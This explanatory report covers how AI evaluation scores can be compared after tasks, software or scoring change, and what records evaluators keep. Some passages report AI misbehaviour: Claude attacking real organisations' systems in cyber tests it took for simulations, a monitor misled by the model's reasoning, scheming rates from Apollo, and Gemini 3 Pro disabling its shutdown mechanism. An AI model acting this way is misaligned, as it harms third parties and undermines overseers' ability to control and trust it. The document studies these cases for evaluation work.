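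### Testing the rule with a second reference model

The 73% depends on the assumption that the new setup changes every model's score by the same amount. Testing this requires a second reference model. Suppose that model scored 85% in the old setup. If the assumption holds, it should score 79% in the new one. A score of 79% would be some evidence for the assumption, but a score of 84% would mean that the new setup lowers strong models' scores less than weak models' scores.

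The evaluators can then estimate the withdrawn model's shift by interpolation. Its old log-odds lie about three-quarters of the way from the first reference model's to the second's, so its shift should lie about three-quarters of the way from the first model's shift to the second's. This raises the prediction from 73% to 77%. Interpolating is safer than extrapolating, so it helps to have one reference model that scored below the withdrawn model and one that scored above it. The reference models should also come from different developers, since Starace found that a scaffold can help one company's models and not another's.

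In the invented case, both models ran in both setups. The September setup raised the March model's log-odds by 0.49 and the successor's by 0.20. If the laboratory had corrected the successor's March score of 50% with the March model's shift, it would have predicted 62% in September, but the successor actually scored 55%. With 100 questions, though, the two shifts differ by less than one standard error, so the laboratory couldn't have told whether the assumption had failed.

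### Linking through shared test-takers or shared items

Schools and examination boards have the same problem when they replace last year's questions. They can link the two tests by having the same people take both, so that any difference in their scores reflects the difficulty of the tests. A bridging run is a link of this kind. Alternatively, they can put some of the same questions in both tests. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on the shared questions but no better on the test as a whole, they are more able and the other questions must have become harder.

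Evaluators can use shared items to link two tests even when no model took both. This method fails if the shared items have leaked, because a newer model that has memorised them looks more able than it is. The evaluators then conclude that the rest of the new test is harder than it is.

Educational testers treat scores from two tests as interchangeable, or "equated", only under strict conditions. The tests must measure the same ability with the same precision. Converting a score to the other test's scale and back must return the original score. Test-takers must have no reason to prefer one test to the other. The conversion must also be the same whichever group of test-takers the testers use to derive it.

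AI evaluations rarely meet all of these conditions. A test of 30 items is less precise than a test of 200, and a new scaffold that lets a model search files may change which ability the test measures. The condition about groups generalizes the constant-shift assumption. It is the easiest to check, because evaluators can calculate the conversion from different reference models and compare the results.

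### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its first time horizon estimates (TH1) with a new series, Time Horizon 1.1, and changed both its task suite and its evaluation software at the same time. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228, and it revised the definition or the estimated human time of 53 others. The remaining 102 tasks are the same in both versions. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by AISI.

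The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For example, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the first series. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Others had been too far behind the best models when they came out to affect the trend. METR ran two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks in the old software before their developer withdrew them. It lists old and new estimates for seven models:

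| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

### Why no constant shift fits

METR's statistical model is a version of the logistic model above. According to METR, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

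p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of h takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of t takes the place of difficulty. METR therefore doesn't estimate difficulty from the models' results. It takes it from human times, which are supposed to put any set of tasks on the same scale. If they did so perfectly, replacing tasks would change the estimates only by chance.

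The new version multiplied the models' horizons by factors ranging from 0.42 for GPT-4 1106 to 1.55 for GPT-5. If it had made the test harder or easier by the same amount for every model, the factors would have been about equal. An evaluator who looked only at their average, about 0.96, would conclude that almost nothing had changed. Using one model's factor to correct another model's old result would give very different answers depending on the model chosen. Opus 4.5's old estimate of 289 minutes becomes 448 with GPT-5's factor and 122 with GPT-4 1106's, while METR measured 320 with the new version.

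Chance may not be enough to explain the changes, even though the new estimates generally fall within the confidence intervals of the old ones. Those intervals show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and much of the suite stayed the same. The changes also have a pattern, because the estimates fell for both versions of GPT-4 and rose for all five newer models.

A stretched scale fits the seven pairs better than a shifted one. A straight line through their logarithms has a slope of about 1.26, so each doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. The line is still off by up to about 30% for individual models, and it is unreliable for models weaker than GPT-4.

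*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests one reason why the GPT-4 estimates moved so far. Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. An AI can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both GPT-4 estimates lie in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate can change the estimated horizon a lot. The 57% fall in GPT-4 1106's horizon may therefore reflect a modest difference in how it did on the new tasks.

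### Separating the tasks from the software

Because the tasks and the software changed together, METR also ran some models in both kinds of software on identical tasks. Five models took the TH1 tasks in Vivaria and in Inspect, and three of them also took the new suite in both. For these three, METR can separate the two changes. These are their time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
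|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the tasks in Vivaria raised the estimate by 23%. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The other two models took only the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270.

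METR then compared each model's scores task by task with a paired t-test, which is based on the average difference between matched scores. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two OpenAI models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. It also compared Vivaria with Inspect on each task, across models. Only 3 of 170 tasks showed a significant difference at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes mainly to GPT-4o and o3.

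The results on the new suite support METR's view that the software played a relatively small part, at least for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The results on the old suite support it less well, because the differences of 17% for o3 and 34% for Sonnet 4.5 are not small next to the changes in the full comparison. Some of that is random variation between runs. Switching to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's estimate on the old tasks by about a third, as much as switching to the new tasks lowered it in Vivaria. An evaluator comparing GPT-4o's old estimate with a newer model's estimate in Inspect therefore shouldn't assume that the software made no difference.

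### The effect on the trend

The new estimates changed how fast AI seems to be improving. These are the times in which the best models' horizons doubled:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (stitched) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new suite than on the old one. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so doublings happen about 26% more often, and growth is a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. The two series use somewhat different sets of models, but the trend steepened mainly because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend, which it accepts because it considers the new suite better.

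So the drop from 165 to 131 days is not evidence that AI development sped up in January 2026. Readers can miss this. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a summary that presents the faster estimate of progress as the most relevant news from the update. The tenfold yearly growth in the title matches a doubling time of about 109 days, the old suite's figure for models since 2024. The new suite's doubling time for the same period is 89 days, which would mean growth of about 17-fold a year.

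METR couldn't calculate a trend back to 2019 from TH1.1 alone, because it had not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It combined the old estimates for these three models with the new ones for the rest, and got almost exactly the old doubling time. This shows that revising the later models' estimates barely affects the long-run trend if the early estimates are right. It doesn't show that the two suites agree over the whole period, because both trends use the same estimates for the three early models.

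The stitch also assumes that the three early models would have kept their old estimates on the new scale, although the estimates for the next oldest models in METR's table fell by 35% and 57%. If the early estimates also fell by half, the best models would have gained about thirteen doublings since 2019 instead of about twelve, and the long-run doubling time would drop to around 180 days. METR also notes that the stitched points lie slightly further from a straight line than the original ones, so some of the apparent acceleration after 2023 could come from joining old estimates to new ones.

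### Later revisions

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve shallower. This lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

METR didn't need a bridging run because it could recalculate every estimate from the stored results. But anyone who copied an estimate before 3 March needs the corrected version before comparing it with a later one. The correction has much less effect on the trend. In the January figures, GPT-4 0314 and Opus 4.5 are about six and a half doublings apart. Cutting the Opus 4.5 estimate by 20% would remove only a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%.

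The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR left out the 34 tasks that are public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Five machine learning research tasks caused nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR believes Opus 4.6 is simply good at tasks of this kind. This is stronger evidence against a constant shift than the January revision is, because only the selection of tasks changed, while the software and the runs stayed the same.

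*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects time horizons much more than their doubling time. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also multiplies all horizons by that factor, so it cancels when one model is compared with another. ErnestScribbler mentions that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would create a bias that does not cancel.

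By spring 2026 the strongest models were near the top of the range that TH1.1 could measure. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In November, METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the suite's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

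Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models did worse at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, so the two kinds of task don't measure quite the same ability. A link between the old suite and the checkable tasks would therefore not extend to the open-ended ones.

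The ratio of the 27 hours to GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours on the TH1.1 tasks does not measure progress, because the two results come from different suites. A fair comparison needs both models' results on the new suite, or results from several reference models on both suites. Doubling times can show whether progress has sped up or slowed down only if they use the same suite and cover the same period. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than January's 131 days for models since 2023 but longer than its 89 days for models since 2024.

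### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks at once through the models they share. Its formula is again logistic:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. Epoch AI estimates all of them together, so it can place a model on the scale even if the model has not been run on every benchmark.

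A small invented example shows how this works, with α set to 1. Model A takes benchmarks X and Y, model B takes only X, and model C takes only Y:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | – |
| Model C | – | 55% |

Model A's log-odds are 0.81 lower on Y than on X, so Y is harder by that amount. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds of model C's 55% on Y gives a predicted score of 73% on X. Model C therefore ranks above model B, although its only measured score is 15 points lower than model B's.

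This comparison depends entirely on model A. If its developer had tuned it for benchmark X and it would have scored 50% without that tuning, Y would be only 0.41 harder than X, the prediction for model C would drop to 65%, and model B would rank first. In a real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one misleading score distorts the results less. The links are weakest between old benchmarks that new models are no longer tested on and new benchmarks that old models can't do at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which uses the ECI as one of four measures of progress, says its main limitation is the shortage of benchmarks that span a wide enough range of model releases. It finds that progress clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that this may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

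METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in a November 2026 report on the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is roughly a doubling in the rate of progress only if each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. The logistic formula assumes this, but the index could rank models well even if it were false. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal steps on a scale can differ in difficulty.

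The index also assumes that a single general ability explains results on all its benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted logistic models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. A single logistic model for all six gave worse results than a separate one for each, so the paper used separate ones. Its aim was to track models during training, and a single index may still summarise large differences between generations well. But a rise in the index is weak evidence for a particular safety claim, such as one about hazardous biology, because skill in that area may not have risen with the rest.

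### Do item difficulties stay the same?

Within a single benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues estimate each item's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply success on the item rises with ability. They then hold these estimates fixed to place new models on the same scale. Models therefore don't have to answer the same questions, and a strong model can get harder ones. With 50 items per benchmark, the method's predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by 8.8 places on average, compared with 15.2 for an earlier way of choosing 50 items.

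This works only if an item that is hard for the 102 models is also hard for the new one. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested something close to this. They ran about 100 open models on translations of two benchmarks, one in mathematics (250 questions in 11 languages) and one in general knowledge (7 languages), and estimated the difficulties separately for each language. Kendall's W measures how far the languages agree on the order of the items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order in all:

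| | Mathematics | General knowledge, by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

The order of difficulty is only moderately stable under translation, and discrimination is much less stable. Agreement was highest between related languages and much lower between distant ones, such as French and Telugu. Some mathematics questions kept nearly the same difficulty rank among the 250 in every language, while others moved by more than 90 places.

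Dhar and colleagues also split their models into two halves and estimated item difficulties separately from each. Within a language, the two sets of estimates agreed strongly. This is good evidence that difficulties hold across models of the same kind. But all the models were instruction-tuned and had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the result gives little evidence about whether the difficulties would hold for a much stronger model, or for one working in a scaffold. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, which suggests that the order of difficulty does change between generations.

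Simple statistical models worked best on AI models and tasks that had not been used to fit them. When Dhar and colleagues used difficulty alone to pick half of the general knowledge questions, the subset typically ranked unfamiliar AI models exactly as the full test did. When they also used discrimination and the chance of a lucky guess, the correlation with the full test's ranking fell to 0.69. Similarly, when METR predicted results on tasks it had left out of the fit, the most accurate version of its statistical model gave every AI the same slope.

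Dhar and colleagues looked for questions whose difficulty had shifted between languages. They took the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least and used them as anchors to align each language's scale with English. They could then test whether each remaining question had become harder or easier than the anchors implied. Evaluators can do the same with a revised safety test by running several reference models on both versions, aligning the scales on the unchanged items, and looking for items whose difficulty has changed more than chance would explain. If only a few have changed, evaluators can leave those out when linking the two scales. If most have changed, the old scores can't be converted to the new scale, and evaluators can soundly compare only models that took the same version.

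## What must be recorded for a later comparison

Evaluators need stored records to regrade old answers, compare two runs item by item, or correct a statistical mistake, as METR did in March 2026. Suppose someone disputes the 15-point lead in the invented case three years later, when the March model and the engineers who tested it are gone. Anyone settling the dispute can use only what the laboratory kept.

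### The records and the questions they answer

| Record | Question it answers if someone challenges the result |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint, provider and date | Which model did the laboratory test, and how did the host run it? |
| Exact prompts | Could the wording explain the gap? |
| Background information | Did one model know more, or have more permission, than the other? |
| Scaffold code and version | Could the software explain the gap? |
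| Tools, network access and hardware | Could one model do something that was impossible for the other? |
| Budget, both the limit and the amount used | Did failed runs get stuck, or did they run out of tokens? |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | How much could the score vary by chance? |
| Result for each item, with a stable label | Does the gap hold on the shared items, and is it larger than chance? |
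| Judge, rubric and verdicts | Would the gap survive if one judge marked both sets of answers? |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Does the gap depend on which runs the testers dropped? |
| Full transcripts | Did the model do the task, refuse, cheat or recognise the test? |
| Discarded elicitation attempts | Did both models get the same effort, and did the testers report a lucky setup? |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the judge's logs as well as the model's, and recording the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without labels, someone could later mistake a trial with a broken tool for a real result.

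Saving the prompt template is not enough, because other text also reaches the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the instructions may come partly from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. In AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", a sign to the model that it was in an evaluation. Researchers noticed this only later, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

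Dubois and colleagues also give an example record for a test on 40 hacking challenges. It lists ten runs per challenge, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, unlimited submissions, a ReAct scaffold, and tools for running Bash and Python code. It also notes that the agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but that nobody had told them explicitly that it was an evaluation. The record doesn't include the checkpoint or the system prompt's wording, so an outside reader would still need the logs.

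The researchers removed incomplete runs before analysing their logs. That is reasonable when checking logs for faults, but it can distort a capability score. If a model's runs crash mostly on long tasks, dropping them makes the model look better. Evaluators should therefore record which items the dropped runs came from and why each run ended.

### What transcripts can reveal

Kirgis and colleagues studied logs from τ-bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer under an airline's policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the policy. When they left those tasks out, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, averaged over 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models solved, on average, only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts.

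The researchers used very low success rates as one sign of a faulty task, which could inflate the corrected score. But they also checked the tasks by hand, and another team had already found many of the same faults.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash in these tasks, even though the models' overall scores were similar.

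### Anthropic's review of its stored runs

Stored logs can reveal errors in an evaluation's setup that the evaluators missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of logs from 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach.

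Anyone relying on the prompts would have classed these runs as offline tests, because only the logs show that the model had internet access. That access could raise a score if the model finds a solution online, or lower it if the model spends its budget attacking the wrong target. Scores from these runs therefore cannot safely be compared with scores from a sealed environment.

Anthropic reported in September that its first automated search had missed a set of transcripts, which it found while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

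If the model still exists, investigators can also use a stored log to test an explanation. In July, Anthropic accepted the explanation that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the saved transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real barely changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards believing it was in a simulation.

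The same transcript shows why evaluators should store a model's reasoning and actions so that they can separate them later. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the reasoning, but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

### What the public record leaves out

Few published results come with the records listed above. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 results public as of 4 June, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the 50,461 groups lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test.

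This is a minimal requirement, because the basic fields for ordinary tests are only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. A result could include both and still omit the prompt and the judge. For agents, the basic fields also include the evaluation plan and limits, which were missing from every group. Developers documented their results less well than outsiders did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them.

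Only one party had reported 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually have no second result to check against. Where several organisations had reported a score, Reuel and colleagues flagged a divergence if

(highest score − lowest score) / range of the metric > 0.05

Of the 181 groups with scores from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by the equivalent of more than 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100%.

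The 181 groups are less than 0.4% of the total and not a random sample, so they don't show that half of all evaluation results are unreliable. Of the model and benchmark pairs reported by more than one party, only 7.2% diverged on at least one metric.

The threshold also doesn't account for chance. In the earlier example with 198 questions, each score varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so two runs of the same model would differ by more than 5 points about 2% of the time. With 50 questions of the same kind, they would differ by that much almost a quarter of the time.

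Some divergences may come from matching the wrong results. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the audit's software identified 77.4% correctly. One organisation reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The audit gives only limited evidence about safety evaluations. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. This suggests that outsiders report most public safety scores, but not that anyone has repeated them, because a score may come from only one outside tester. The 96.5% and 51.9% cover all kinds of benchmarks, so they don't show whether safety results are better documented than the rest. The audit also can't cover unpublished tests, and a field missing from the public record may still exist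 in an evaluator's private logs.

### Choosing the setup before seeing the score

Even a perfect record of the final setup does not show how the testers chose it. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts whose scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high. A record of the 19 discarded prompts lets a reader see this bias, and testing the chosen prompt on new items removes it.

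The international network recommends dividing the items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning. With the laboratory's 100 questions, this could mean 5 for exploration, 70 for tuning and 25 for the final score.

Reserving only some of the questions for the final score makes that score less precise. A score near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points on 25 questions, compared with 5 on all 100. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a laboratory with so few questions would do better to write more or to tune on a smaller set. The laboratory also has to record which questions were in each set. Otherwise the September team might tune its prompt on questions that the March team had reserved for the final score.

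Testers who record items separately can still choose a convenient scoring rule afterwards, such as the treatment of cheating that makes their model look best. Pre-registering the scoring, exclusions and analysis guards against this. The network's version of pre-registration also has evaluators review and approve a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model for testing.

Evaluators may still need to change a plan, as Gringras did. Pre-registration makes such changes visible, so readers can ask whether the changes favoured the conclusion. Nobody can know the best elicitation prompt in advance, but evaluators can register how many rounds of tuning each model will get, which items they will use for tuning, and how they will pick the final setup.

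No benchmark in the *Evaluation Cards* corpus has a link to a pre-registration. But the field for this link is optional, so this is weak evidence about how often evaluators pre-register.

### Keeping details confidential

Publishing the whole record can do harm. A transcript of a successful hacking or biology test may work as instructions. Published questions can contaminate later tests and spoil the comparison the record was meant to support. Scaffolds and prompts may be trade secrets, and logs can contain private data. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

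Researchers at Princeton University argue that evaluators need transcripts to judge whether an agent acted safely, because an agent can take a harmful step and still give a correct final answer. In response to worries that sharing transcripts raises problems of contamination, trade secrets and privacy, Kirgis and colleagues say that developers can anonymise them and give independent evaluators controlled access.

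METR has already played this role for Anthropic. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on sabotage risk and judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. Despite this confidential access, METR (2026) publicly criticised some of the report's reasoning and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment.

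For the hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR read a wide range of transcripts and question staff, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Eight weeks may be long enough to investigate a recent incident, but the agreement wouldn't help someone who challenges a score three years later. To help with a later challenge, the third party would need its own copy of the records from the start, so that the company could not lose them or refuse access once a dispute began.

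A third party can also hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme that tests submitted models on blind data. NIST warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

Some records are safe to publish even when the questions are secret. If the laboratory gives each biology question a code number and publishes which questions each model got right, outsiders can run a paired test without seeing them. For each confidential file, the laboratory can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If someone alters a transcript, its hash will no longer match the published one, so a reviewer can check that the file is the one the laboratory stored in March.

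## How much weight an earlier result keeps in a later dispute

Good records show what happened in an old run, but they don't settle how much it should count once a newer run disagrees with it. That depends on the claim someone wants to support with it:

| Claim | What the old result still supports | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | The whole claim, if the success was genuine | Evidence of a shortcut, a leaked answer or outside help |
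| The model can't do this | Only that the methods of the time didn't draw it out | Better elicitation |
| The model misbehaves this often | The rate for that checkpoint in those scenarios | A different checkpoint or different scenarios |
| Model A does better than model B | The order, if later changes of setup affect both models alike | A change that helps one model more |

### Why a success outlasts a failure

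Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network, and a second team using a different scaffold can't reproduce the break-in. The first result stands, because the model did break in. The later failure suggests only that the model is unreliable or needs a particular scaffold. To overturn the first result, a critic has to show that the success wasn't genuine. If the tester helped the model, the result supports a narrower claim, as when small models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in a function that someone had picked out for them.

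Probability theory shows how lopsided the evidence is. Let *e* be the chance that a test draws out a capability the model has, and *f* the chance that the test records a success when the model lacks it. A success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by e/f. A failure multiplies them by (1 − e)/(1 − f). If the odds start even and f is 1%, the chance that the model has the capability becomes:

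| Chance that the test draws it out (e) | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 20% | 95% | 45% |

A model's success on even a poor test is strong evidence that it has a capability, but failure on a poor test is almost no evidence that it lacks one. The same table shows why failures lose weight over time. In March, evaluators might reasonably believe that their methods catch a capability 90% of the time, so after a failure they put the chance that the model has it at 9%. If better methods in September show that the March methods would have caught it only 20% of the time, that chance rises to 45%, even without a new run of the model.

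Evaluators can estimate *e* by trying their methods on models trained to hide a known skill. They should also consider how long they had to test. SecureBio, which evaluates models' biology skills, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The disclosure standard that SecureBio used says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, and testers may well find a capability in that time that they missed in four days.

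A successful attack can also be weaker evidence than people assume. OpenAI warns that giving a safeguard test too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. If an attack works only with resources that no plausible attacker has, it shows that the safeguards can fail, but not that they are likely to.

### Rates and rankings

A single instance of bad behaviour proves that a model can behave that way, but the rate is harder to apply in a later dispute. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes tests in which some models were given a goal and told that nothing else mattered. Apollo treats any rate above zero as proof that a model can work out that scheming would serve its goal. It isn't confident that a model that schemes in 70% of runs is more capable of scheming than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may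 be less inclined to do it.

Apollo also compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the released model. The released model schemed about half as often as the early checkpoint when neither was given the strong instruction, but there was no significant difference when both were. If someone quotes the early rate against the released model, the size of the error therefore depends on the scenario. Apollo had advised Anthropic not to deploy the early checkpoint, and later wrote that it was still unsure whether this advice had been adequate or overly cautious.

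A small change in the scenario can affect a result more than the choice of model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on research in which Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when alone and in 31% when another AI model was present. Neither figure is Gemini 3 Pro's general rate of resisting shutdown.

Rankings follow a simple rule:

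new lead = old lead + (change in A's score − change in B's score)

A new setup that adds 12 points to both models' scores leaves the lead unchanged. In the invented case, the September setup helped the March model more, so its successor's lead shrank from 10 points to 3. To judge whether an old ranking still holds, a reviewer only needs to know how much more the new setup could help one model than the other.

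### A formula for discounting an old result

Suppose an earlier test gave a model 40% and a later test in a different setup gave the same model 52%, each with a standard error of 3 points. Someone wants the best estimate of the model's score in the later setup. If the setups were identical, each result would get half the weight and the estimate would be 46%. Because they differ, the earlier result has a second source of error, which the weights should include:

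weight ∝ 1 / (sampling variance + variance between setups)

If changing the setup typically moves a score by 6 points in either direction, the weights are:

| | Sampling variance | Variance between setups | Total | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier result | 3² = 9 | 6² = 36 | 45 | 1/6 |
| Later result | 3² = 9 | 0 | 9 | 5/6 |

The estimate moves from 46% to 50%. The later result includes no variance between setups because the dispute is about how the model does in that setup. If the dispute were about how the model does across setups of this kind, both results would include the extra variance of 36, and their weights would be equal again.

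Adding questions to the old test can raise its weight to at most a fifth, because even with no sampling error its variance would be 36, against 9 for the newer result. Repeating the old test in the old setup has the same limit, because every repeat shares the same deviation. The formula doesn't include age, so a three-year-old run keeps its full weight if the dispute is still about the same model and setup.

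The hard part is choosing the 6. Evaluators can estimate it from models that several teams have tested in different setups. Epoch AI, for example, measured 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the published figure was 65%, and attributes the gap to differences in settings. The expected squared gap between two setups is twice the variance between setups plus the two sampling variances. If both scores had a standard error of 3 points, that gives

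(10² − 3² − 3²) / 2 = 41

or a spread of about 6.4 points. One pair is far too little to rely on, and a pair that people noticed because the scores disagreed will exaggerate the spread. The estimate should come from many models and from the same kind of test. It should also come before anyone sees how it affects the dispute, since a person who dislikes an old result can make it disappear by assuming a large enough spread.

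### When the direction of the bias is known

The formula assumes that the old setup was as likely to raise the score as to lower it, but people often know which it did. If a model scored 40% with 1 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, any weighted average of the two understates what the model can do with the larger budget. The 40% should count as a lower bound, not as evidence against the 60%. When there are several lower bounds, the highest is the most informative.

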